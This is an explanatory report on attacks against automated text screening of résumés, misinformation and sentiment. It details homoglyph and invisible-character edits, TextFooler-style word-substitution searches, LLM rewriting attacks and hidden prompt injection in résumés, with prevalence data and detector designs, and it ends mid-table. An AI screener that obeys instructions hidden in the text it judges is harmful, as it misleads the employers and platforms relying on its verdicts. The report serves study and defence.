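# Manipulating automated text screening in hiring, misinformation detection and sentiment analysis: risks, evidence and safeguards

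## What do these systems do, and what counts as an attack on them?

Automated text screening uses software to read documents and score, sort or filter them before a person does, or instead of a person. Employers apply it to résumés, and online platforms apply it to posts and articles that may be false. Companies and traders apply it to headlines and social media posts whose sentiment may be related to sales or share prices. Some of these programs are classifiers, which assign each text to a category such as "credible" or "not credible". Many newer ones rely on a large language model (LLM), a model trained on large amounts of text that can follow written instructions. In each case, the writer of the text controls the input and may have a stake in the result. An adversarial input is text that someone writes or alters so that the system produces a result its operator would not endorse.

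### Screening job applications

A job application usually arrives as a file, often a PDF, and enters an applicant tracking system (ATS), software that collects and searches applications. The ATS extracts the text and sorts it into fields such as employer, dates, degree and skills. It then compares the candidate with the job's requirements, either by matching terms or by asking an LLM to judge the fit. The recruiter receives the result, typically as a ranked list. The text that the ATS extracts can differ from what a person sees on the page.

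An LLM's judgment can take several forms, and the choice affects what a manipulation can achieve. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) sets out a reference design for a résumé screener and tests six forms: a shortlist-or-reject decision, a grade from 1 to 5, a score from 0 to 100, a checklist of qualifications, a comparison of two résumés and a ranking of four. For a software engineering post, MiniMax-M3 lowered its average score from 72.0 to 59.5 when the researchers removed three required qualifications, yet it still shortlisted every version when they asked for a yes or no. The cutoff score that best matched a model's own shortlisting decisions ranged from 53 to 73 across four models. Adding ten points to an applicant's score could therefore change the outcome at one employer but not at another.

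Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), describes much the same sequence for applicants in *Here’s what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026). It adds that an employer may reject an application that scores below a set threshold before any recruiter looks at it. The employers in the ICO's *Key findings* used such tools mostly for graduate jobs and roles that attract many applicants. Some also began with "kill questions", which are yes-or-no questions such as whether the applicant may legally work in the UK.

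Surveys of how many employers work this way disagree widely. SHRM, the American association of human resources (HR) professionals, found in December 2025 that 39% of respondents had AI in their HR function and 27% had it in recruiting. Among organisations with at least 5,000 employees, 60% had it somewhere in HR. Recruiting here includes scheduling interviews and placing job adverts, so the share that screens résumés with AI is smaller. SHRM's February 2025 survey gives 43% for AI in HR, 51% for recruiting and 44% for résumé screening. If each percentage is a share of the group before it, only about 10% of organisations screened résumés with AI, but SHRM does not make clear whether it is. SHRM did not weight either sample, which may be why the later survey shows a lower figure for HR as a whole. The later report also gives two sample sizes, 1,908 in the text and 1,722 in the note on method.

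Hiring managers give much higher numbers. In a national survey, 65% of managers also said that AI rejects applicants before a human reviews them, according to the Wisconsin accountants' institute's *73% of employers say they use AI in hiring decisions, survey finds* (2026). In a survey by Resume Genius, which sells résumé tools, about 80% of managers used AI, but only 6% said that it could advance or reject people with limited human review, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI*. The 65% and 6% figures seem too far apart to describe the same practice.

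It remains uncertain how many employers let software rank or reject résumés, and part of the reason may be that employers misjudge their own systems. The ICO's *Recruitment rewired* concludes that many employers with automated recruitment are likely relying on decisions with no meaningful human involvement, and that some wrongly think their tools only support human decisions. That evidence comes from just over 30 employers who volunteered to talk, so it cannot be used to estimate a national rate. British graduate recruiters report little selection run entirely by AI. *How are employers using AI in early careers recruitment?* (2025), from the Institute of Student Employers, puts AI-only systems at 15% for game-based assessments and 8% for other psychometric tests. Some 62% of those employers expect to use AI in recruitment within five years. The SHRM figures, which cover AI in HR as a whole,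 look the firmest.

### Detecting misinformation

In misinformation detection, the input is a post or an article. A classifier may judge the text alone, or a fact-checking pipeline may pick out the claim, search for evidence and compare the two. The platform can then label the post, show it to fewer people or send it to a human reviewer.

In Meta's fact-checking programme, outside organisations rate content. The ratings in Meta's report to the EU for the second half of 2025 include "Altered", "Partly false" and "Missing context". Software can then find copies and near-copies and apply the same label, so a modest number of human ratings can reach a very large number of posts. In the second half of 2023, such labels appeared on more than 68 million items that Facebook and Instagram users in the EU saw, according to Meta data in *Top ten disinformation stories in the EU* from the European Digital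 Media Observatory (EDMO). EDMO stresses that fact-checkers only add context, and the platform decides whether to remove content.

In January 2025, Meta announced the end of its fact-checking programme in the United States (Lacourt, 2025, *Meta terminates its fact-checking programme*). Its replacement, Community Notes, lets users write corrections, and the platform publishes a note only when raters with differing political views agree on it. By September 2026, Meta counted more than 1.4 million contributors and more than 50,000 notes, and it was starting tests in sixteen Latin American countries. Mündges (2026), in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like*, calculates that this is 0.036 published notes per contributor and argues that the totals reveal little about effectiveness. Coverage looks thin on at least one measure. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta says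 Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, found that notes on Instagram reached just 3% of the false posts that one fact-checking site had debunked.

None of these numbers measures how often a text classifier made the initial decision, and most of them come from the platforms. Even an outside assessment such as EDMO's *Implementing the EU Code of Practice on Disinformation* (2025), which covers Meta, Google, Microsoft and TikTok, starts from the actions those companies reported.

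### Scoring sentiment

A sentiment score is a number that represents how positive or negative a text is. A company that monitors its brand might score every post that mentions it, average the scores by day and act when the average drops. Trading systems add a few steps. *Adversarial News and Lost Profits* (Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov, 2026) builds and attacks a system in which an LLM first decides which company a headline concerns and then scores the headline from −1 to 1. The system smooths the scores, combines them with a forecast from past prices and decides whether to buy, hold or sell. Averaging reduces the influence of any single post, but a headline about a company that is seldom in the news may be the only one scored for that company that day.

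Adoption figures are weakest for sentiment analysis. Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus firms slow to adopt AI despite steady improvement* (2025) reports that Eurostat's 2025 survey found 20% of EU enterprises used AI and 11.8% used it to analyse written language. The 11.8% figure covers every kind of text analysis, including sorting invoices and reading contracts, so it is at best a loose upper bound on the share of ordinary firms that score sentiment. There appears to be no public count of trading firms that let sentiment scores influence orders.

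### Terms and measures

The same terms apply to all three uses. The examples for precision and recall both use an invented detector that reads 1,000 stories, 100 of them false, and flags 80, of which 60 are false.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial input | Text that someone writes or alters to get a verdict the operator would not endorse | A résumé ranks first because of a skills list that only software can see |
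| Threat model | A statement of what an attacker wants, knows and can do | An applicant wants an interview, knows that software reads the file, and controls only the file |
| Query budget | The number of times an attacker may try a text on the target system | An applicant who may apply once has a budget of one |
| Attack success rate | The share of attempted manipulations that change the verdict as intended | 30 of 100 reworded false stories now pass as credible: 30% |
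| Precision | The share of flagged items that deserved the flag | 60 of 80 flagged stories are false: 75% |
| Recall | The share of items deserving a flag that the system flags | The detector finds 60 of 100 false stories: 60% |
| False rejection | Turning away a legitimate text or candidate | A scanner discards an honest résumé over white text left in a template |

An attack success rate means little unless the reader knows how success was defined. If someone had falsely added those three missing qualifications to the engineering résumé, the attack would count as a success in a study that measured any rise in score, but as a failure in one that measured changed shortlisting decisions.

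Precision depends heavily on how rare the target is. Suppose that 100 résumés in 10,000 contain hidden text, and that a scanner catches 90 of them while wrongly flagging 2% of the rest. It would flag 198 honest applicants, so more than two thirds of its flags would be wrong. Companies also use the word loosely. In its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), Meta uses "enforcement precision" to describe its finding that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of pieces of content that users produced in a quarter. Precision is usually calculated as a share of removals, which are far fewer. If users produced 200 billion pieces, an error rate just under 0.1% would mean nearly 200 million wrongful removals. Meta also reported that the number of false positives more than doubled in the last quarter of 2025.

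### Adaptation, gaming and deception

Many people adapt their writing to automated systems without attacking them. An applicant who spells out an abbreviation or cuts a muddled paragraph helps both the software and the recruiter. This honest adaptation also includes rewording something to escape a mistake. *Addressing Strategic Manipulation Disparities in Fair Classification* (2022) gives the example of users who must rephrase harmless posts that a filter has censored. The posts were harmless before and after the rewording, so the operator should welcome the new result. Other people change the facts being assessed. An applicant who takes a certification course becomes better qualified, and *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) models such efforts as real improvement, accounting for how hard each feature is to change.

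Gaming means writing for the machine in ways that tell the reader nothing new, such as repeating phrases from the job advert. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) defines gaming as strategically using methods that are neither dishonest nor against the rules but give a person "an unintended advantage". In its example, a school admissions formula counts the books in a household because that number predicts a child's success at school. Parents who learn this can fill the attic with unread books.

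Deception involves false content, or content that the writer conceals from human readers. Hidden text, which software extracts from a document but a person does not see, is deceptive even when it is true, because the recruiter cannot weigh it. A false story is deceptive even if its wording is sober. In sentiment analysis, a company that announces a loss in cheerful language is gaming the score, while one that pays for posts from invented customers is deceiving people as well as software.

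Gaming is hard to fit into the definition of an attack. An employer has no complaint if repeated keywords bring a well-qualified applicant to the top, but would reject the ranking on learning that they had lifted a weaker applicant over a better one. Employers' rules are also vague. In the ISE survey, 46% of employers had no problem with candidates using AI at some stages, 29% advised against it but took no action, and 45% had given applicants no guidance on it.

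### Why manipulation is to be expected

Hardt and colleagues describe screening as a game between two players. The first, Jury, publishes a classifier *f* that answers +1 (accept) or −1 (reject). The second, Contestant, starts with features *x*, sees the rule, and may change the features to *y* at a cost *c*(*x*, *y*). Contestant's payoff is

*f*(*y*) − *c*(*x*, *y*).

Jury wants the verdict on the altered features to match the truth about the original ones. Moving from −1 to +1 is worth 2, so a contestant whom the rule would reject changes something whenever an acceptable *y* costs less than 2. A contestant whom the rule already accepts stays put. The 2 comes only from the choice of scale, and the general condition is that manipulation pays when the gain from a better verdict exceeds the cost. Real attackers must also reckon with failure and with getting caught. A simple extension of the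 condition is

*p* × *V* > *c* + *q* × *L*,

where *p* is the increase in the chance of a good verdict, *V* is what that verdict is worth, *q* is the chance of detection and *L* is the resulting loss.

In the books example, Jury (the school) can counter this by publishing a higher threshold. Suppose a child truly qualifies with 100 books at home, and each extra book costs 0.04 on the scale of the game. If the school publishes 100 as its threshold, households with 51 to 99 books will buy enough to get in, because even 49 books cost only 1.96. If it publishes 149 instead, a household with 100 books will still buy the 49 it needs, but a household with 99 would have to pay exactly 2 and will not buy. The school again admits the right children, but families with 100 to 148 books must now buy more to get a place they already deserved. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018) calls the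 expected cost to qualified people the "social burden". This burden can fall unevenly. *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (2018) describes groups that face different costs for the same change, and cites the industry that prepares students for the SAT, the American college entrance test.

The model assumes that the rules are known, and employers and platforms rarely publish theirs. Hardt and colleagues regard secrecy as a weak defence, however, because details leak and outsiders can often infer a rule from its decisions. The model has a more serious limit when applied to text. Raising the threshold works in the example because a worse starting point makes the threshold harder to reach. Hiding a few lines in a PDF takes a strong applicant and a weak one the same few minutes, so no threshold can separate them on that basis.

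Some manipulations undermine the attacker's own goal. Hardt and colleagues tested their method on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, and reasoned that a spammer who deletes a link to malware has defeated the purpose of the message. Their classifier outperformed a standard one when there was even a small amount of gaming, including when they had misjudged how much spammers would lose by changing their messages.

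Applicants have little chance of getting any one job, and trying to trick the screening software takes them little time. *Early careers recruitment in 2025* (Isherwood, 2025) covers 155 British employers that handled over 1.8 million applications and hired about 31,000 people, or one for every 58 applications. Suppose a job is worth £5,000 more to an applicant than the next best option, and a trick raises the chance of getting it by half. The expected gain is about £43 for a few minutes' work, before any penalty. Legitimate rewriting also takes little effort with software, and 64% of the 3,207 candidates in CharityJob's *AI in Job Applications 2026* (2026) had used AI to help with an application. However, applicants have little information about the screening. The threat model in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026)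 assumes that they know automated screening is common but cannot observe the employer's system or try texts on it.

A propagandist wants to reach many people, and a fact-check label threatens that reach. EDMO cites Meta's statement that 95% of people do not click through to a post with such a label. But the propagandist can publish one story in many wordings from many accounts and see which versions avoid a label, so they may be able to make many attempts and lose little when any one post is caught. Their main constraint, like a spammer's, is that a reworded version is useless if it no longer conveys the intended message, in this case the false claim.

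The market manipulator has the most to gain but also faces the most obstacles. In the paper by Rizvani and colleagues, the attacker knows that a trading system reads headlines and knows at least one stock it trades. The attacker must still gain access to the headline itself, either as a rogue editor or by breaking into the news feed, and can do so on only one day. Cruder attacks have already happened. The paper cites the 2013 hack of the Associated Press's Twitter account, which was used to report explosions at the White House, and the Emulex fraud of 2000, in which a fake press release sank the company's shares. Such an attacker risks prosecution. The attacker in the paper also aims only to reduce the victim's returns, and profiting from that loss would require the attacker to make a well-placed trade, which leaves a record.

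## How can a text change a machine's verdict while reading the same to a person?

A person reads the words displayed on a page or screen, while a program converts the characters stored in the file into numbers and scores those. Attackers exploit three consequences of this difference. A file can contain text that it does not display. A classifier can depend more on particular words than on the meaning of the sentence. An LLM receives its operator's instructions and the document under review as one continuous text, so it can treat a sentence in the document as an instruction.

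### What the file displays and what software extracts

A PDF stores each piece of text with its position, size and colour. Extraction software mostly takes just the words, so even text that a person cannot see reaches the screening system. Zhang and colleagues list four ways an applicant can use this: text in the colour of the background, text about one point high, text beyond the page edge or behind another element, and text in a layer that PDF viewers do not show. An applicant needs only an ordinary PDF editor to do this. On a web page, a short piece of formatting code can hide a phrase from readers while a program that collects headlines still picks it up.

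Changing a single character can also alter a machine's verdict. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character in the world's scripts, includes many characters that look alike and some that are invisible. *Bad Characters* (Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues, 2021) describes four kinds of edit that leave the displayed text the same or nearly the same.

| Edit | What the attacker does | What the program receives |
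|---|---|---|
| Invisible character | Adds a character with no width | An unknown symbol, which may split a word in two |
| Look-alike letter (homoglyph) | Swaps a letter for one of the same shape from another alphabet | A rare or unknown word |
| Reordering | Stores letters in a different order, with control codes that display them normally | The letters in their stored order, plus the codes |
| Deletion | Adds a character followed by a backspace | The extra character and the backspace |

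Deletions are the hardest to use in practice. Copying text from a screen usually loses the deleted characters, so the attacker has to submit the raw file or data directly.

Look-alike letters work because language models process text as tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words, rather than letter by letter. A program called a tokenizer splits the text into these tokens and gives each a number. Common words often have their own token, while unusual strings break into short pieces. The Latin "o" and the Cyrillic "о" look identical, but the usual encoding stores the first in one byte and the second in two. Tokenizers trained mostly on English also learn fewer and shorter fragments for Cyrillic, according to *Beyond Two Bytes per Letter* (2026).

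Suppose that a tokenizer has a single token for "losses". If an attacker replaces the "o" with the Cyrillic letter that looks the same, the word no longer matches that token and might be split into three: "l", the Cyrillic letter, and "sses". What the model learned about "losses" is tied to the missing token. Older systems with a fixed dictionary replace the whole word with one "unknown" symbol. Boucher and colleagues found that Google Translate translated "paypal" correctly into Russian until they swapped in a Cyrillic "a", when it produced the Russian word for "father" instead. *Text Processing Like Humans Do* (2019) found that swaps between similar-looking characters affected human readers mildly or not at all.

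Criminals used these tricks before researchers measured them. In 2018, attackers put zero-width characters into malicious links to get past the filters in Microsoft's Office 365, as *Fall of Giants* (2021) recounts. *Bad Characters* added an automated search for the most damaging places to edit, with at most five edits per text in its main tests. Look-alike characters, reorderings and deletions reduced the performance of IBM's toxic-content classifier by up to 75%. In one example, the toxicity score of an insult fell from 96.8% to 8.2%. Against a model that sorts texts by emotion, up to 79.2% of attacks produced the label the researchers had chosen. Invisible characters had no effect on either model, probably because the models' tokenizers discard them. The effect of an edit can therefore depend on how a system cleans its input.

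Recent work shows that look-alike letters can still fool many smaller classifiers. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) tested a detector of machine-written text built on RoBERTa, a language model often used to build classifiers. The detector caught every unaltered sample. When 5% of the characters were replaced with look-alikes, about 14 per text, it missed 13% of samples, and at 20% it missed 41%. Replacing more than 20% made little further difference. The detector handled paraphrases well, so a system that copes with rewording may still fail on look-alike letters.

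Edits that fool a system in the laboratory may not work in practice if an upload form or phone network strips out the odd characters. Salman, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*, tested this by sending spam from a newly registered SIM card to messaging apps on real phones, and kept only the edits that survived delivery. Every system they tested was vulnerable, including the apps, online spam-checking services and freely available models. Making such edits takes little expertise, since garak, an open-source tool for testing LLMs, includes all four kinds from *Bad Characters* as a ready-made test.

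### Surface cues and meaning

An attacker can also leave the characters alone and change the words. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, state the task as a search. Let *f* be the classifier and *x* the original text. The attacker wants a new text *x′* such that

*f*(*x′*) ≠ *f*(*x*) and similarity(*x*, *x′*) ≥ *ε*,

where *ε* is the lowest similarity the attacker will accept. Trying every combination is hopeless. A sentence of 20 words with 50 possible substitutes for each has more than 10³⁴ versions. Their program, TextFooler, uses a greedy search, which makes the best available change at each step and does not go back:

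1. Delete each word in turn and record how far the classifier's confidence in its verdict falls. Rank the words by that fall, leaving out function words such as "the".
2. For the highest-ranked word, collect up to 50 near-synonyms. Keep those that are the same part of speech and leave the sentence similar enough to the original.
3. Submit a version with each remaining substitute. If any of them flips the label, choose the one closest in meaning to the original and stop.
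4. If none does, keep the substitute that lowers the confidence most and move on to the next word.

A linear sentiment model gives each word a fixed weight, adds the weights to get a sum *s*, and converts the sum into a probability of "positive" with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−*s*)). For example, the sentence "Profit rose despite heavy losses" could have invented weights of +0.6 for "profit", +0.5 for "rose", −0.2 for "heavy" and −1.6 for "losses". The function word "despite" has no weight.

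| Version | Sum | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|---|
| Original | −0.7 | 33% |
| Without "profit" | −1.3 | 21% |
| Without "rose" | −1.2 | 23% |
| Without "heavy" | −0.5 | 38% |
| Without "losses" | +0.9 | 71% |
| "losses" becomes "deficits" (−1.1) | −0.2 | 45% |
| "losses" becomes "shortfalls" (−0.3) | +0.6 | 65% |

Removing "losses" changes the result most, so the search starts there. Replacing it with "deficits" raises the probability but leaves the label negative. Replacing it with "shortfalls" flips the label, and the search ends after seven queries. Any substitute with a weight above −0.9 would also have flipped it. A reader learns much the same bad news from either sentence. The weights differ because a model learns them from examples. If "losses" appears in thousands of negative training texts and "shortfalls" in only a few, "shortfalls" gets a weaker weight.

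In a neural network, a word's influence depends on the words around it, so the attacker cannot look up each word's weight in a list and has to query the classifier instead. TextFooler also needs the classifier's confidence scores, because the attacker could not tell from the label alone which substitute came closest to changing the verdict.

*TextBugger* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2018) introduced the first well-known attack of this kind on commercial services. The attack ranks sentences and then words by importance, and tries five edits on each important word: inserting a space, deleting a letter, swapping two neighbouring letters, replacing a letter with a similar-looking or nearby one, and substituting a related word. Like look-alike letters, the misspellings turn a word in the model's dictionary into an unknown one. On long film reviews, the attack succeeded every time against the sentiment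 services of Amazon and Microsoft, 97.1% of the time against IBM's and 70.1% against Google's. Attacking Amazon's service took under five seconds per review and changed 1.2% of the words. Choosing the right words was essential, as random edits to 10% of the words succeeded less than 3% of the time against the researchers' own models.

Li and colleagues report that human readers correctly recognised 94.9% of the altered texts. *ReinforceBug* (2021) disputes how faithful such texts are and argues that the success rates are overstated, because in its own tests TextBugger changed more than 59% of the words on average and altered nearly all the web links in one set of tweets. The two papers tested different texts and models, which may explain part of the difference.

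TextFooler attacked BERT, then one of the strongest language models for classification, without using misspellings. It cut BERT's accuracy on long film reviews from 90.9% to 13.6% by changing 6.1% of the words. On a fake-news dataset, accuracy fell from 97.8% to 19.3%. The attack needed an average of 1,134 queries per film review and 4,403 per news article. It also did not fully preserve the meaning of some texts. In a test of sorting news by topic, it changed 22% of the words, and the average similarity score was only 0.57 out of 1.

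Word substitution still works on classifiers of this type. Singh, Brownlee and Elawady (2026), in *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text*, replaced the greedy search with a genetic algorithm, which combines parts of its more successful attempts. In the best case, it cut a model's accuracy from 76.8% to 5.8%, while an earlier method cut it to 27.6%. But it changed nearly twice as many words as the methods it was compared with, and the altered texts were slightly less similar to the originals. Attackers can also exploit both gaps at once. Roadhouse, Shardlow and Williams (2024), in *MMU NLP at CheckThat! 2024*, ranked the words in misinformation texts by importance and then put look-alike letters into them.

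### Instructions and data in one stream

To screen a résumé with an LLM, software builds a prompt from the operator's instruction, perhaps to rate the candidate from 0 to 100, followed by the text extracted from the file. The model processes both as one sequence of tokens and generates a reply. Markers can label which part is the instruction and which is the résumé, but the model has only learned to treat them differently, and nothing in the sequence forces it to. If the résumé contains a sentence that reads like an instruction, the model may follow it. Steering an LLM's output by placing content in the material it judges is called prompt injection.

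In direct prompt injection, the person using the system types the conflicting instruction, as when a customer tells a shop's chatbot to ignore its rules. In indirect prompt injection, the instruction is contained in material from elsewhere, such as a résumé, a web page or a news story. The operator's software adds that material to the prompt, and the operator may never read it. Screening systems mainly face the indirect form because they exist to process text written by outsiders.

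Zhang and colleagues distinguish instruction injection, which tells the model what to do, from data injection, which only adds content, such as a hidden list of skills. Only instruction injection depends on the mixing of instructions and data. A hidden skills list could also raise a candidate's score in a keyword-matching program with no LLM. Training a model to ignore instructions in a résumé would therefore not protect against the skills list.

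An inserted instruction alone often fails because the model continues with its original task. Attackers may therefore add a phrase that cancels the earlier instruction, or a fake answer that makes the original task look finished. They can also use software to adjust the wording until a particular model gives the desired reply. The result is often gibberish to a person, and many of these methods need access to the model or repeated queries, which a job applicant does not have. The attacker must also guess what the operator asked for, because an injected verdict of "not spam" is little use if the operator wanted a score out of ten.

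### Do LLM classifiers resist better?

The answer depends on the attack. In *From Insight to Exploit*, Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B to classify spam, hate speech, toxic comments and false political statements. They counted only texts that the model had classified correctly before the attack. The ranges below cover five datasets.

| Attack | Success against GPT-4o | Success against Llama-3-70B |
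|---|---|---|
| Typos, synonyms and unguided paraphrases | 0–1% | 0–1% |
| Prompt injection | 0–6% | 38–100% |
| Rewriting by LLMs with feedback | 47–97% | 61–100% |

The small edits in the top row resemble those that defeated commercial services in 2018, but they almost never worked here. That is an improvement, though the test did not include a long word-by-word search like TextFooler's. Both models date from 2024, so the exact rates are probably out of date.

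Sultana and colleagues attribute the difference in prompt injection to training. OpenAI trained GPT-4o to prioritize the operator's instructions over those in the user's text, while Llama-3-70B makes no strict distinction between them. Newer models are not always safer. *Semantics as a Shield* (2025) gave sentiment classifiers a few worked examples, then measured their accuracy under prompt injection. With the ordinary labels "positive" and "negative", GPT-4o was right 88% of the time and GPT-5 only 49%. Mistakes the models would have made without an attack also lower these figures.

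The effect of look-alike letters also varies. When Rizvani and colleagues put them into company names, o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, matched 88% of headlines to the right company, down from 97%. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 94.5% to 50%, and that of FinBERT, a smaller model trained on financial text, fell from 90% to under 1%. *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* (2026) reports that popular LLMs recognise many look-alikes and restore the original character. But it also reports that most of those models failed to recognise one version of the digit 7 that people read easily.

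Better comprehension doesn't protect a model when the hidden text is ordinary content. If a headline contains an invisible clause about severe losses, a model that interprets the clause correctly will lower the headline's score. GPT-5 reversed its verdict on 43% of such headlines. *ZeroGAR* (2026) found a similar pattern in a different task, classifying items in a network partly from their text. Systems built on three stronger language models each lost more than 22% of their accuracy under text attacks, compared with 16% for one built on the older Vicuna-7B, possibly because the stronger models rely more on meaning and so are more affected by misleading content.

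### How cheap rewriting changed the attacker's task

The rewriting attack that worked so well in Sultana's tests divides the job among several LLMs. One explains why the target reached its verdict, another turns the explanation into instructions for changing the text, a third rewrites the text, and a fourth scores how much of the meaning survived. If the target's verdict stays the same or the meaning has changed too much, the system tries again with that feedback, for up to eight rounds. It needs only the target's label, not its confidence scores. With GPT-4o, it cost an average of seven cents per text. A simpler version, in which one LLM does everything except the similarity check, cost 1.5 cents. Against GPT-4o, the simpler version did equally well on toxic comments but only half as well on spam text messages.

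LLMs also reduce the number of queries an attacker needs. A platform would probably block someone who submitted thousands of versions of one article, so *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* (Przybyła, 2024) allowed only 50 versions. The method uses a small, openly available LLM to rephrase each part of the text, then splits the result into separate changes. In one example, it extracted three changes from a rephrased sentence about rising food prices: "rise of" became "surge in", "is resulting in" became "has caused", and "discontent" became "unease". It tries the changes in different combinations, keeping the five most promising versions at each stage.

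The advantage was greatest on long texts. Against one neural classifier of hyperpartisan news, the method changed the verdict on 29% of articles. BERT-ATTACK, a leading word-substitution method, changed none, because it ranks words by deleting each one in turn, and for an article that step alone would take more than the 50 queries allowed. On single sentences of propaganda, the method changed 56% of verdicts and BERT-ATTACK changed 48%.

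Fluent rewriting now takes little skill or money, so the number of times an attacker can query the model is a more important limit. A job applicant with one submission would have to practise on another model and hope that the result carries over. It sometimes does. Boucher and colleagues found that inputs designed to confuse Google's translator also worked on Microsoft's, and vice versa. But Salman and colleagues cite research showing that a text that fools one model may not fool another, and that differences in tokenizers matter most.

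The attacker must also keep the message intact, and published success rates may be too high because a model scores how similar the altered text is to the original. When Sultana and colleagues read the output of their simpler attack on Llama-3-70B, they found that many texts were much shorter than the originals and kept only fragments of them, although Llama had scored them as highly similar.

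## How often do applicants hide text in résumés, and can employers detect it?

About one résumé in a hundred contains hidden text that seems intended to influence screening software, according to the largest count so far. Zhang and colleagues ran a detector over 196,682 résumés held by hireEZ, a recruiting software company, and it flagged 2,030 of them.

Of these résumés, 83,277 came from a hireEZ product that matches applicants to jobs, and date from July 2024 to November 2025. The detector flagged 993 of them (1.19%). The other 113,405 came from several providers' applicant tracking systems, and date from July 2019 to December 2025. The detector flagged 1,037 of those (0.91%). The researchers take the similar rates as a sign that the practice is widespread, but the two averages cover different periods. In late 2025, the rate was about 50% higher in the matching product (about 1.0%) than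 in the tracking systems (0.67%).

All the data also come from one company, hireEZ, which has an interest in the subject. According to Duke University's own account of the research, *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools* (Kingery, 2026), a co-author was hireEZ's chief AI scientist while it collected the résumés. The researchers have published the code for their method but cannot release the résumés, so outsiders cannot reproduce the count.

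### What applicants hid

Data injection, meaning hidden text that gives the AI no instructions, accounted for 90.5% of the flagged résumés in the matching product and 95.7% in the tracking systems. Lists of skills were the most common kind. Other résumés included hidden job histories, a professional certificate or requirements copied word for word from the advert. The researchers did not verify any of these claims, so some of the hidden skills may have been real.

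Based on these percentages, only about 140 résumés, or one in 1,400, contained instruction injection. About 60% of these combined several techniques, such as cancelling the earlier instructions and then supplying a favourable verdict, while about 28% only made a demand. None contained machine-optimised gibberish, which is unsurprising because applicants have little access to the employer's model. A detector of hidden text would also miss such a string if the applicant left it visible.

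Zhang and colleagues suggest that applicants prefer data injection because it is more reliable. Sorting a résumé into fields may discard a hidden instruction but keep a hidden skill. The study did not test this hypothesis, but a later paper, *ResumeShield* (2026), lists it among the things the study "reports".

The practice occurred across different types of applicants. Technology workers supplied the most flagged résumés, but mainly because there were so many of these workers. Their rate was close to average. People with master's degrees had slightly higher rates than those with bachelor's degrees in both datasets (1.26% against 1.07% in the matching product). Entry-level and executive candidates had above-average rates, and managers had the lowest. Many of the groups are tiny. For example, the low rate for people with PhDs is based on seven flagged résumés in one dataset and five in the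 other. The researchers warn employers not to use these differences to prejudge anyone.

### Whether the practice is growing

In the tracking-system data, the rate stayed between 0.6% and 0.8% from late 2019 to late 2023. It was about 1.2% in both halves of 2024, then fell to 0.67% by the second half of 2025. The rate in the matching product also fell, from around 1.5% in mid-2024 to about 1.0% in late 2025. Its monthly figures varied between 0.8% and 1.6%, probably partly by chance, since 1% of a month's sample is only about 50 résumés.

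The paper's abstract says that prevalence "has increased noticeably over the past one to two years". Kingery goes further, describing a trend that is "accelerating quickly" and numbers that rose sevenfold between July 2024 and November 2025. Prevalence did rise from 2023 to 2024, but it fell in the newest data. The sevenfold figure appears to refer to an estimated count, which the researchers calculated by multiplying each month's rate by the total number of résumés in the matching product. If the rate fell by a third while the count rose sevenfold, the total number of résumés must have grown about tenfold. hireEZ therefore has many more manipulated résumés to deal with, mostly because it handles more résumés overall.

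Zhang and colleagues attribute the jump in 2024 to publicity about prompt injection and the later fall to applicants' growing fear of getting caught, but they could not test either explanation. A change in which employers supplied the data could also have caused the temporary rise. The steady rate before 2023 is easier to explain, because hidden keywords are much older than LLM screening. Fortune (2024) described white-font keywords as a trick that had "been around for years".

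Hidden instructions to the AI may still be increasing even as the total falls. They made up 9.5% of flagged résumés in the newer dataset and 4.3% in the one that goes back to 2019. That would fit what recruiters, companies and candidates told the New York Times in 2025, that the trick had become much more common that year. But the datasets differ in more than age, and the paper gives no yearly figures for hidden instructions alone.

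### How the detectors work

The detector behind the 1% figure, which the researchers call the Hybrid Cascade Detector, first applies four rules to each piece of text in the PDF:

1. It flags text smaller than a set size, such as 4 points.
2. It measures the distance between the colour of the text and the colour of the background, and flags anything below 15.
3. It renders the area around the text as an image and measures how much the brightness of the pixels varies. A standard deviation below 3 means that the area looks blank.
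4. It counts the pixels that differ from the background, and flags text that marks less than 1.5% of its area.

The colour rule treats each colour as a point with red, green and blue values from 0 to 255. The distance between two colours is

√((*R*₁ − *R*₂)² + (*G*₁ − *G*₂)² + (*B*₁ − *B*₂)²).

Black text on a white page scores about 442. White text on a page whose red, green and blue values are each eight steps lower scores about 14, so the rule flags it.

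These rules also catch accidents, so an LLM (GPT-5 in the study) then classifies whether each flagged passage is an attempt at manipulation. One such passage is enough to flag the whole résumé. Because only about 2% of résumés reach the LLM, and it processes only their suspicious passages, checking a résumé costs an average of a hundredth of a cent and takes an average of 1.35 seconds.

The second detector, the Visual Discrepancy Analyzer, relies less on fixed rules. It turns each page into an image and separately extracts all the text from the file. A model that processes both images and text then finds words that are in the extracted text but not in the image, and judges whether someone hid them on purpose. This could catch hiding methods that no rule covers, but it takes about 25 seconds and costs 1.3 cents per résumé. Checking all the résumés this way would have cost about $2,680 instead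 of $20, which is still little for a large employer. Time was a greater problem than money, as about a quarter of the résumés from the matching product dropped out of the comparison between the two detectors, mainly because the second one timed out on long documents.

### How often the detectors are wrong

Both detectors produced a result for 62,029 résumés. The researchers then checked samples by hand, counting a flag as correct only if the text was in the file, was hard or impossible to see, and looked like a deliberate attempt to influence screening.

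| Which detector flagged it | Résumés | Checked by hand | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 517 | 100 | 100 |
| Rules and LLM only | 276 | 100 | 60 |
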